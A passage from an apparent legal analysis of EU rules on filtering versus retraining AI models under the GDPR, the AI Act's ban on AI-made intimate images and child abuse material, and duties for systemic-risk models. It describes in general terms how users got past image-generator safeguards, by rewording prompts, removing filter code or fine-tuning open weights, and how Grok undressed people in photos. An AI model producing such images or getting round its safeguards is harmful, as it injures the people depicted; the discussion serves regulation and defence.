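The same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no result is more than about 1.11 times as likely with the record as without it, so there would be very little to erase if someone requested erasure. But the guarantee covers only one record. If 50 web pages mention the same person and each counts as a record, the effective ε for that person is 5, and a result can be up to 148 times as likely. Protection is therefore weakest for people who appear in many records, who are also the people a model is most likely to have memorised.

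According to the EDPB, measures aimed at a model's outputs can make it harder to obtain personal data through questions, but may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. A filter can therefore help a developer with only one of the two tests. It cannot make a model anonymous if someone with the weights could extract personal data from them.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the model is anonymous, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

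### Hamburg's contrary view

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had reached a different conclusion in a discussion paper in July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion. The commissioner argued that large language models store no personal data, because they learn mathematical relationships between tokens and so have no entry for any particular person. On this view, a person can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully, provided its own inputs and outputs complied with the GDPR.

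If Hamburg is right, a good output filter is all that an erasure request can require.

The argument that a model stores only relationships between tokens, and therefore no personal data, is weak. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that only a machine can read. If the relationships between tokens reliably produced a person's address, the model would still contain that address, just as the models in the Munich case contained song lyrics.

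Hamburg's stronger point is that identifying someone from the weights may take too much effort. The Court of Justice does not treat a person as identifiable if identifying them would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour. Most private individuals appear on a few web pages at most, so an attacker with the weights might learn nothing reliable about them. The EDPB's approach can accommodate this. A model that has memorised a celebrity's biography is not anonymous, but it does not necessarily contain data about everyone in its training set. If nobody can extract a person's details by any reasonable means, there would be nothing about that person in the weights to erase. This is an inference from the EDPB's opinion, which considers whether a whole model is anonymous and says little about individual requests.

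### How a filter helps to justify training

Few developers ask for consent before training on text from the web. They usually rely on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a company to process personal data for a legitimate interest. This matters for erasure because a person can object to this processing, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The EDPB applies a three-step test that resembles proportionality, except that the company has to justify its own conduct. First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, so a developer may not use personal data if it could achieve its purpose with a model that involved none. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not override the company's.

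The necessity test can be stricter here than in the cases about public authorities. The EDPB says the less intrusive alternative must work "just as effectively", the same standard as in the earlier formula. But it also quotes an Advocate General's advice in *Huber*, a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents, that an alternative need only "perform adequately". Under that standard, a developer might have to remove names and addresses from its training data even if the model became slightly worse.

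Filters matter at the balancing step, where the EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can tip the balance towards the developer, together with techniques applied after training to remove or suppress personal data. Other measures include replacing real names with fake ones in the training data, delaying the use of collected data so that people can object, and letting people report memorised data so that the developer can try unlearning. A company that builds on someone else's model may also benefit from filters that it cannot circumvent, which implies that a filter it could switch off should count for less.

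A measure that the GDPR already requires does not count in the developer's favor in the balancing test. If a developer needs a filter to keep data secure, the developer cannot also present that filter as making up for collecting the data.

### Orders up to erasing the model

An authority that finds an infringement can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. Where partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB accepts that the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. Relevant factors include the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible.

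The authority may also consider what the developer could do instead. The EDPB's example is retraining, which is milder than destroying the model. The EDPB does not mention filters alongside retraining, but its list is not exhaustive, so a developer could still offer a filter. The authority would then have to decide whether its aim was to stop disclosure of the data or to end the unlawful storage.

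The opinion gives developers a strong reason to change the model. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the weights still contain personal data, the unlawful training can count against the company when it relies on legitimate interest to run the model. Another company that deploys the model must check where the data came from and whether an authority or a court has found an infringement. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier infringement does not make its later use unlawful, though the authority can still punish the original training. Filtering the output does not have this effect if personal data can still be extracted from the weights.

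### What authorities have done

The most prominent case began in March 2023, when the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT. It let the service return a month later, after OpenAI gave people a way to have inaccurate information about them erased. OpenAI told the Garante that correcting the information was technically impossible at the time. The Garante accepted this for the purpose of lifting the ban, but it did not rule that blocking or deleting answers satisfied Articles 16 and 17.

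In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. OpenAI had acquired a recognised establishment in Ireland before the Garante made its decision, so the case should have gone to the Irish authority.

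The allegations remain open, but they would not settle the choice between a filter and a change to the model, because none of those listed by ADVANT Nctm concerns accuracy or erasure. The firm lists alleged failures to report a data breach, establish a legal basis for training, inform users, check their ages and carry out an earlier order. In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, again mainly over legal basis, transparency and age checks.

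No EU authority appears to have ordered a developer to erase or retrain a large language model because of personal data in its weights. Such orders are possible in practice, since in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Those models were much smaller and had a single purpose, though, so deleting them cost Everalbum far less money than deleting a leading chatbot's model would cost its developer.

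Developers have also blocked models from writing certain names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write one of these names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Another was Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. "David Mayer" was also blocked, and OpenAI said a tool had flagged that name by mistake.

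Blocking a name stops the false claim, but it also stops every true statement about that person and anyone else with the same name. A historian called David Mayer would disappear from answers about his own books. noyb had raised a related problem in April 2024, when it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him. Filters have since improved, and one that checks the meaning of an answer could block only the false date. The service could instead look up the correct date before answering, which would correct the answer without changing the weights, as the web search did for Holmen.

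### Whether blocking is erasure

The argument for accepting a filter is that personal information harms a person when someone sees it, and an effective filter prevents that. The GDPR does not define erasure, and in 2018 the Austrian data protection authority held that a company could comply with an erasure request by removing the link between the data and the person, even if future technology might restore that link. The Court of Justice has also accepted that removing links from search results can protect a person without deleting the underlying information.

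The EDPS gives this argument some official support, because its guidance treats output filtering as a fallback. In the guidance's example, Jane Doe wants her data deleted from a deep neural network whose weights may represent other people as well as her. To deal with incomplete erasure, the EDPS recommends retraining or approximate unlearning, and adds that output filtering "can be used" when unlearning is "not viable". It does not define "viable". The guidance is addressed to EU institutions, which have their own data protection regulation, and the EDPS warns readers not to treat it as a set of compliance rules.

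The strongest objection to counting filtering as erasure comes from the structure of the GDPR. Article 18 gives people a separate right to restrict processing, under which a company keeps the data but generally may not use it. This describes a filtered model well. If filtering counted as erasure, it would be hard to explain why the legislature created both rights and let people choose between them when their data was processed unlawfully.

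The comparison with search engines also has a weakness. A search engine that removes a link stops pointing to a page that someone else has published, often lawfully, whereas a developer that blocks an answer still holds the information in its own model. The information remains available to the company's staff, to anyone who steals the weights and to users who get past the filter. The last risk applies to one of the EDPS's suggested safeguards, which prevents a model from repeating training text word for word. According to the research paper that the EDPS cites for it, this gives "a false sense of privacy", because a model can reveal the same information with small changes to the wording.

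If a hosted model's weights still contain the personal data, a filter is better seen as restricting the processing than as completing the erasure. Whether they contain it should be decided by a test with the filters off. If a competent tester with access to the weights cannot obtain the person's details by any reasonable means, there is nothing left to erase. If the tester can obtain them, the staged remedy suggested for the song lyrics also fits here. The developer would add a filter at once and remove the data in the next version it trains.

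That delay is easier to justify as a limit on the authority's order than as a reading of Article 17, which demands erasure "without undue delay". An authority would find it hard to defend an order to retrain the model immediately over one correct date of birth, given the cost and the small remaining risk. It could defend a much stricter order if the model had memorised the medical records of thousands of patients.

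The argument for filtering mostly fails for open-weight models, because users can run them without the filter. Publishing a list of blocked names with the model would also reveal who had asked for erasure. The developer can correct its own copy and release a new version, and the GDPR requires it to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But the developer cannot identify everyone who has an old copy.

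The useful safeguards for open weights are therefore those applied before publication: cleaning and deduplicating the data, limiting memorisation during training, and testing for extraction. Companies that download the model are responsible for how they use it, while private individuals who use it purely for personal purposes are outside the GDPR. Hamburg's view has its harshest consequences for open weights, because a person would have no claim over the published weights and would have to pursue each company whose chatbot produced the information.

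### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to address part of this problem. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI. The member states' governments in the Council rejected the article in an April 2026 compromise text, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but the position they agreed on 21 October 2026 includes it as Article 88bis.

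It is not yet law, so the existing GDPR still applies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two will follow.

The article would change less than its supporters and opponents suggest, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for training and the balancing test would still apply. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that the safeguards the Council added, including the right to object, apply anyway. This is true when a company relies on legitimate interest, but according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council would extend the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the right as "largely theoretical" after training, because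 there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from the model.

The Omnibus would also add a less noticed exception to the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data, such as health information, for data that ends up in AI training unintentionally. As Cornelißen describes the Council's version, a company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

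This would make removal the legal default and allow a filter only where removal is "technically impossible". Read literally, that condition would almost never apply to a developer that still had its training data, because it could always clean the data and retrain. The Commission's proposal instead allowed a filter where removal would take disproportionate effort, which would let a developer weigh the cost of retraining against the risk to the people concerned. Neither condition would help the developer of an open-weight model much, since anyone who downloads the weights is a third party.

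## The EU ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material

Another part of the Digital Omnibus is already law, and it applies to services like the image generator in the earlier examples. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of a general image generator can avoid the ban with good enough safeguards. The preamble to the new law lists changes to the model, filters and monitoring as possible safeguards.

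"Nudifier" apps had caused scandals for years, as Koever recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), but Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, attracted far more attention. X gave Grok a picture-editing function in late December 2025, and users found that a few words could make it undress the person in an ordinary photograph. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. After a worldwide outcry, X had to block Grok from undressing real people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A company can add a block like this without changing the model's weights.

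The Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, and the investigation still appears to be open. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, calls it a "critical stress test" for the act. But the act covers only online platforms and search engines. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, explain that the act could apply to Grok because X had built Grok into its network, but not to a nudifier that runs on its own website. The AI Act can apply to such a nudifier because it regulates the tool instead of the place where people share the pictures.

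### What the ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

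Point (ba) does not cover cartoons or pictures of people who don't exist. It also allows editing the background of an existing nude photograph, because that exposes nothing new. Seck and Maier pointed out that the drafts would have missed many of the pictures Grok made, such as those of women in bikinis. The final text has the same gap, because it excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. However, it counts exposed buttocks as intimate, so it would cover some pictures of people in swimwear.

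These limits affect the choice between filtering and changing the model. Whether a nude picture is unlawful under point (ba) depends on whom it shows and whether that person agreed, and a model's weights determine neither. Cleaning the training data therefore also weakens uses that the ban doesn't cover, such as life drawing and nudes of invented people. A filter can check whether the user has uploaded a photograph of a real person, but it can't tell whether that person consented. The easiest solution for a general image service is to refuse every nude edit of an uploaded photograph, including those that consenting adults want.

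Child abuse material is different because consent is irrelevant and hardly anyone has a lawful use for it. Exceptions, such as police work and safety testing, depend on national law. Ordinary users therefore lose nothing when developers remove this material from the training data. Removing it may not be enough, because a model that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able to combine the two.

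### When a provider breaks the ban

Article 5(1a) bars providers from putting a system on the market in two situations. One is when the system's purpose is to make the forbidden material, so an app sold for undressing strangers in photos is banned even if it filters other content. According to the preamble, the provider of an app meant for lawfully making intimate pictures of real people should have a reliable way to collect and prove those people's consent.

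The other situation is the one relevant to general image generators and chatbots. Here the ban applies only if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

After the Grok incident, any provider of a photo editor can foresee that people will try to use it to undress someone. It is harder to tell what counts as "reproducible", because the regulation doesn't define the word. Presumably an instruction that works most of the time counts and a single chance result doesn't, but many cases fall in between. For example, a user who succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, as calculated earlier, and a court could call that reproducible.

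A court also has to decide whether to assess the system with its filters on or off. The text deals with safeguards separately, which suggests asking first what the system could produce without them. Otherwise a good filter would take the system outside the ban before the court considered safeguards, and the separate safeguards test would rarely matter. Article 5(1a) also lists the system's training as something that can make the outcome foreseeable. A model-level safeguard can therefore help a provider in either of two ways. If the model can no longer draw a convincing naked body, the outcome isn't reproducible and no filter is needed. If it still can sometimes, the cleaning or retraining counts as one of the safeguards.

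Training the model for days on a new collection of nude pictures is probably a significant technical modification, while typing a cleverer prompt is not a technical modification. Downloading a small add-on trained by someone else, or deleting the line of code that calls the filter, takes a few minutes and no expertise, so a court would have good reason to call either change insignificant. Whether a modification counts as significant matters most for open-weight models.

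The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that someone reports. The duty to correct fits awkwardly with the rest of the provision because the AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available for the first time. A provider whose filter was adequate in January might argue that a way around it discovered in June cannot make the January launch unlawful. But no one can correct misuse before it happens, so the duty makes little sense unless it continues after launch. A court would probably interpret it as continuing, at least for a hosted service that the provider constantly updates.

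Article 5(1a) treats users more leniently than providers. It covers deployers, the AI Act's term for people or organisations that use a system, only when they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a pupil who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate for fun doesn't break this ban, though he may well commit a crime under national law. For many victims, the provider's safeguards are the only protection the AI Act offers.

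### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12, the part of the preamble that explains the ban, gives examples of safeguards. In the terms used here, two of them are model-level and the rest are wrapper-level:

| Safeguard in recital 12 | Level | Example in the image service |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Model | Remove explicit pictures before training |
| Refusal training | Model | Train the model to decline undressing requests |
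| Safe prompt design and output controls | Wrapper | Add standing instructions and check finished pictures |
| Guardrails on prompts | Wrapper | Stop a forbidden request before it reaches the model |
| Content classification and filtering | Wrapper | Detect a real person's nude body in a picture |
| Usage restrictions | Wrapper | Limit who may edit photographs of people |
| Abuse detection | Wrapper | Close the accounts of users who keep trying |
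| Notice and action | Wrapper | Let a victim report a picture and act on the report |

The recital lists these as measures that safeguards "could include", without ranking them or requiring one from each level. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had called for prevention both in the underlying model and at the prompt, but the adopted text does not require this.

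The recital also states that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or alter images, which helps a provider that prefers to filter. A model may therefore be able to draw a real person naked as long as the system around it reliably keeps the image from users. The ban differs in this respect from the Munich judgment on song lyrics and from the right to erasure, both of which can apply to what the weights contain.

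The provider still has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Under recital 12, they must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. If every large company's filter were weak, a provider could match its competitors and still fail this test, because it would have no evidence that its filter sufficiently reduced that likelihood. Koever reports that OpenAI and Google block prompts asking for a real person naked, but that users can get round the blocks.

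The reference to the state of the art could also indirectly require model-level safeguards. If most leading providers start to clean their training data as well as filter their output, as OpenAI does for its image generator, a provider that only filters may fall below the state of the art even if its filter performs well. A regulator should be slow to conclude this, because a practice can be common without being necessary, and the evidence that cleaning keeps knowledge out of a model comes mainly from language models and subjects such as biology and medicine, not from nude pictures. Still, a provider that relies on a filter alone would be wise to record why cleaning the data would have added little.

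The article requires reliable prevention, which seems to allow very few failures, while the recital's milder phrase "sufficiently reduce" allows for some images getting through. Where the two conflict, the article prevails. They are compatible if "reliably" means that the safeguards work consistently against foreseeable tricks, not that they work every time. Seck and Maier accept that no technical safeguard can fully prevent such images, and so do Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann. A stricter reading would ban nearly every general image generator, which is hard to reconcile with the recital's inclusion of usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

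Evidence that safeguards work is harder to get for child abuse material, because a tester who gets past the filter may create an illegal image. The regulation does not rule out testing where national law provides a defence for it. A provider may therefore be able to test its safeguards thoroughly in one member state but not in another. For adult material, testers can use photographs of people who have agreed to it.

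### How the ban compares with the proportionality test

The legislature assessed the proportionality of the bans itself in recital 14. It acknowledged that they restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and named the rights they protect, including dignity, private life and the rights of the child. It described the bans as closely tailored, partly because providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. It concluded that the bans respect the essence of the restricted rights, have a basis in law and are proportionate, which are the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. However, the legislature didn't compare the bans with any milder rule in the recital.

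The stages of the test can be matched to parts of the ban, with some gaps:

| Stage | Matching part of the ban | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Safeguards must demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the material | A permitted failure rate and a way to measure it |
| Necessity | Providers of general systems may choose among safeguards | A comparison of how heavily each safeguard burdens users |
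| Balancing | Measures must be reasonable for the specific system | Any mention of cost, or of lawful pictures blocked by mistake |

The most serious gap is at the balancing stage. The adequacy test in recital 12 counts only how much forbidden material gets through, so a provider that refuses every picture of a human body would do very well on it. Recital 12 protects lawful uses such as virtual fitting rooms and medical images only by placing them outside the ban, and nothing requires a provider to keep offering them. Because a company risks a large fine for blocking too little and no penalty for blocking too much, a cautious one will block too much. Given what *Poland* requires of filters, an authority applying Article 5 should also ask for the rate of mistaken refusals.

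The recital gives privacy a little more attention. It suggests that providers that keep control of a system use methods to track and report misuse, "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". It gives no guidance on the choice discussed earlier between monitoring users closely and making the model less capable.

The ban itself would probably survive a challenge, because its aim is serious and it lets the provider choose the means, as the order in *UPC Telekabel* did. The harder cases would concern what an authority demands under the ban. Because the ban covers what a system produces, the necessity test would always have to consider a better filter as a possible alternative to retraining. To justify requiring retraining, the authority would have to show that the available filters don't work well enough, or that they work only with monitoring that users should not have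 to accept.

### A hosted generator with a strong filter

Suppose users of the image service make 10,000 attempts a month to undress a real person, as in the earlier example, and the filter stops 98% of them. The model can draw the pictures and the provider knows that people ask for them, so compliance depends on the safeguards. Two hundred successes a month may be too many under a law that requires reliable prevention, depending on how competing services perform and how the successes come about. If they are scattered accidents, the filter is doing what the recital calls for. If most come from a few people who try fifty times each, the provider also needs to close accounts quickly, which the recital's reference to abuse detection covers.

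With that addition and good test results, the service probably complies without changing the model. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued for this outcome, writing that the law should not ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass only "with considerable effort". The final text doesn't use those words, but it calls on providers to deal with foreseeable circumvention, and a workaround that takes an expert a week to find is less foreseeable than replacing "undress" with a synonym.

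### The same generator after a reported circumvention

Now someone reports a way of wording requests that gets the service to undress a person. It works in 60% of attempts and spreads on a forum, so that 1,000 of the month's 10,000 attempts use it. Those 1,000 attempts produce 600 pictures, and the other 9,000 produce 180 at the old failure rate of 2%. The total is 780, nearly four times as many as before, so the provider's earlier test results no longer reflect how often its service fails.

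The circumvention alone doesn't prove that the provider broke the law, because recital 12 calls for correction when prevention fails. But the speed of the correction matters. If users make 20 pictures a day with the trick, they will make 40 if the provider repairs its filter in two days, and 1,800 if it leaves the filter alone and spends three months retraining the model. The immediate correction therefore has to be in the wrapper. If the provider can't repair the filter quickly, it can suspend photo editing for pictures of people, though this would also block users who only want a new background.

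The case for changing the model gets stronger if the repair doesn't last. If users find a new version of the trick every week, the provider can hardly claim that its filter reliably prevents the banned material, even if it blocks each version quickly. Unless the provider permanently withdraws the function, refusal training or cleaner data for the next model might then be the only adequate measure. The regulation doesn't specify how many failed repairs are too many. An authority could reasonably start by setting a deadline for a filter that passes an agreed test, and demand a change to the model only if the provider misses that deadline.

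### An open-weight generator with a removable filter

Downloadable image models are already a practical problem. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's investigation of image tools on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Seven of the nine top tools would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, and only 3% had any moderation.

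Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights on its own is only a model. A developer that publishes the weights with an interface and a filter has released something much closer to a system. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so the legislature evidently expected the ban to apply to some of them. If the ban doesn't cover bare weights, a developer could avoid it by leaving the filter out, which is an odd result. Whoever builds a nudifier on those weights would be the provider of the banned system, and the developer might have other duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

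If the ban does apply, a removable filter will seldom be adequate. Anyone who can follow a short set of instructions can delete it, which is foreseeable circumvention without significant technical modification. The developer's better options involve changing the model itself. Before release, the developer can clean the training data and test how much work it takes to restore the capabilities this removed. A user who restores them by fine-tuning may have made a modification significant enough to take the resulting model outside the ban.

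Recital 12 takes account of a system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)", but only in the sentence about correcting circumvention after it has happened. A developer could argue from this phrase that the law should expect less of open releases because they make most safeguards impractical, but that reads too much into it. Expecting a developer to recall copies from thousands of private computers would be unreasonable, but it is reasonable to expect care before publication, when the developer still has every option. Asking less of a developer because it chose an irreversible form of release would also reward the riskier choice.

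Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann worried about the effect on open-source developers and wanted whoever removes the safeguards to be liable instead. Koever reports that the new rules do this by treating the altered system as a new one, but neither Article 5(1a) nor recital 12 contains such a rule. The AI Act's general definition of a provider has the same effect when someone removes the filter and offers the system to others, but not when someone removes it for private use. The original developer may also be liable if removing the filter took no significant technical modification.

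Criminal law may fill part of the gap. INHOPE, an association of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, says in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the Parliament and the Council agreed on a revised directive in June 2026. The directive would also cover AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material. The agreement still needs formal adoption.

### A vague standard with heavy fines

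Seck and Maier, who work for the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, criticised the drafts in March for lacking detail on which safeguards would be sufficient, so that each provider could interpret effectiveness in its own way. They wanted the law to require providers to explain in detail how their safeguards work and how well, in a form that independent technologists could check. The final recital improves on the drafts somewhat by adding references to the state of the art and demonstrated reduction, but it does not require providers to publish their evidence or let outsiders test it.

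The penalties make the vagueness matter more. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €700 million. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. A nudifier business that takes in €2 million a year therefore faces a fine of at most €140,000. That may not deter it much, although an authority can also take the product off the market. According to Recital 15, some penalties may be criminal in nature, and under the Charter people must be able to know in advance what conduct the law punishes.

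Enforcement is also uneven. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities handle most of the others. Germany's network regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, according to Koever. But in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudifiers on their services.

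A defender of the wording can reply that one provision has to cover a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, a shop's virtual fitting room, a hospital's anatomy software and a student's open-source project. Hash lists and account bans suit some of these and are useless for others. A fixed list of required techniques would also go out of date quickly, and providers could adopt every technique on it and still block few of the banned images. This is why recital 12 ties the standard to the specific system.

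The reply justifies leaving the technique open, but not leaving the standard for results open too. An authority could prescribe a test without prescribing a safeguard. For example, it could require 1,000 attempts using a published set of known tricks. If none succeeded, the true failure rate against those tricks would very probably be below 0.3%, since a safeguard with that failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of stopping 1,000 independent attempts. The test could also count refusals of lawful pictures. A provider could pass with a filter, a retrained model or both, and would know beforehand what results it had to achieve.

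Guidelines would suit such a test because the Commission can revise them as attacks change. It published draft guidelines on the ban on 2 December 2026 and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will show how the Commission intends to apply the ban, but they don't bind the Court of Justice, which will ultimately decide what "reliably" requires.

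## General-purpose models with systemic risk and models with public weights

The ban on intimate images applies to AI systems, so a provider can comply with it by putting a good filter around a capable model. The AI Act also directly regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into their own products. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) defines this as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and that can spread at scale and harm, for example, public health or security.

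Article 51, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training run. A model with 100 billion weights therefore crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is just as capable.

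Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. This is the duty that matters most for the choice between filtering and retraining. The provider must also test the model, including by attacking it, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

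Article 55 doesn't specify how to mitigate a risk. Someone could argue that only a change to the weights counts, because the article applies to model providers and a filter is part of a system. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission's AI Office, rules out that reading for companies that sign it.

### Measure 5.1 and "appropriate" mitigation

The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal standard, while those that don't must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wrote, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, that they drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

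Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). It gives examples without ranking them. Model-level examples include filtering and cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Wrapper-level examples include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, and staging access by admitting vetted users first or by initially withholding the weights.

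A signatory can't simply choose the cheapest of these, because its mitigations must be "appropriate". According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), "appropriate" will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. The mitigations must also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning meant to remove them, given how the provider releases the model. A filter can meet this condition on a hosted service but not when it comes with downloadable weights.

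Finally, the remaining risk must meet criteria for acceptable risk that the provider set in advance. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues' summary of Measure 4.2, a provider whose model fails these criteria must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it, add mitigations, and then reassess the risks. Under this procedure, whether filtering or retraining is enough depends on whether it brings the risk down to the acceptable level.

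The procedure's weakness is that the provider both writes the criteria and judges the result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations and call on the EU to build the capacity to check them.

Cost matters less here than in data protection law. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take their severity and probability into account, but it doesn't mention cost. A provider can still object to the cost of an order from the Commission, because the general principle of proportionality binds the Commission whatever the Code contains.

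### Design before controls in Article 9(5)

The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, do rank safeguards. Under Article 9(5), providers must first reduce risks by design, then add controls for those that remain. They must also provide information and, where appropriate, training to the firms that use the system.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive fields the Act lists, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

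If a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the provider could retrain the model on better data, or leave the model unchanged and add a program that adjusts the rankings. If "design" means the model's weights, the provider has to try retraining first.

The wording doesn't go that far, because it refers to the design of the *system*, which includes the software around the model. Many providers will also build their tools on another company's model that they cannot retrain. For them, good design might mean choosing a different model, or using the model to extract facts from a CV but not to rank people.

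But design can't include every filter either, because the separate step of control measures would then have nothing to cover. It is sensible to distinguish components that determine how the system does its job from those that catch mistakes afterwards. A ranking method that isn't given applicants' sex would be design, while an alarm that alerts staff when a shortlist contains no women would be a control. By this test, all changes to the weights are design, and so are some wrapper-level safeguards.

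Arguing for the broad meaning of design carries a risk for providers. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the new dates generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If design includes filters, adding a substantial one could bring an old system under the whole regime.

Article 10 provides a firmer basis for requiring work on the model. It requires a provider that trains a model for a high-risk system to examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate them. An output filter doesn't replace this direct legal duty to apply a model-level safeguard. Article 55 has no comparable duty for the most capable models, so the Commission would have to justify any demand for cleaner data case by case.

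### What the Commission can order

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it acts through the AI Office. Its powers increase in severity:

| Power | Article | Main condition | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | The information is needed to assess compliance | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | None |
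| Request mitigation | 93(1)(b) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None |
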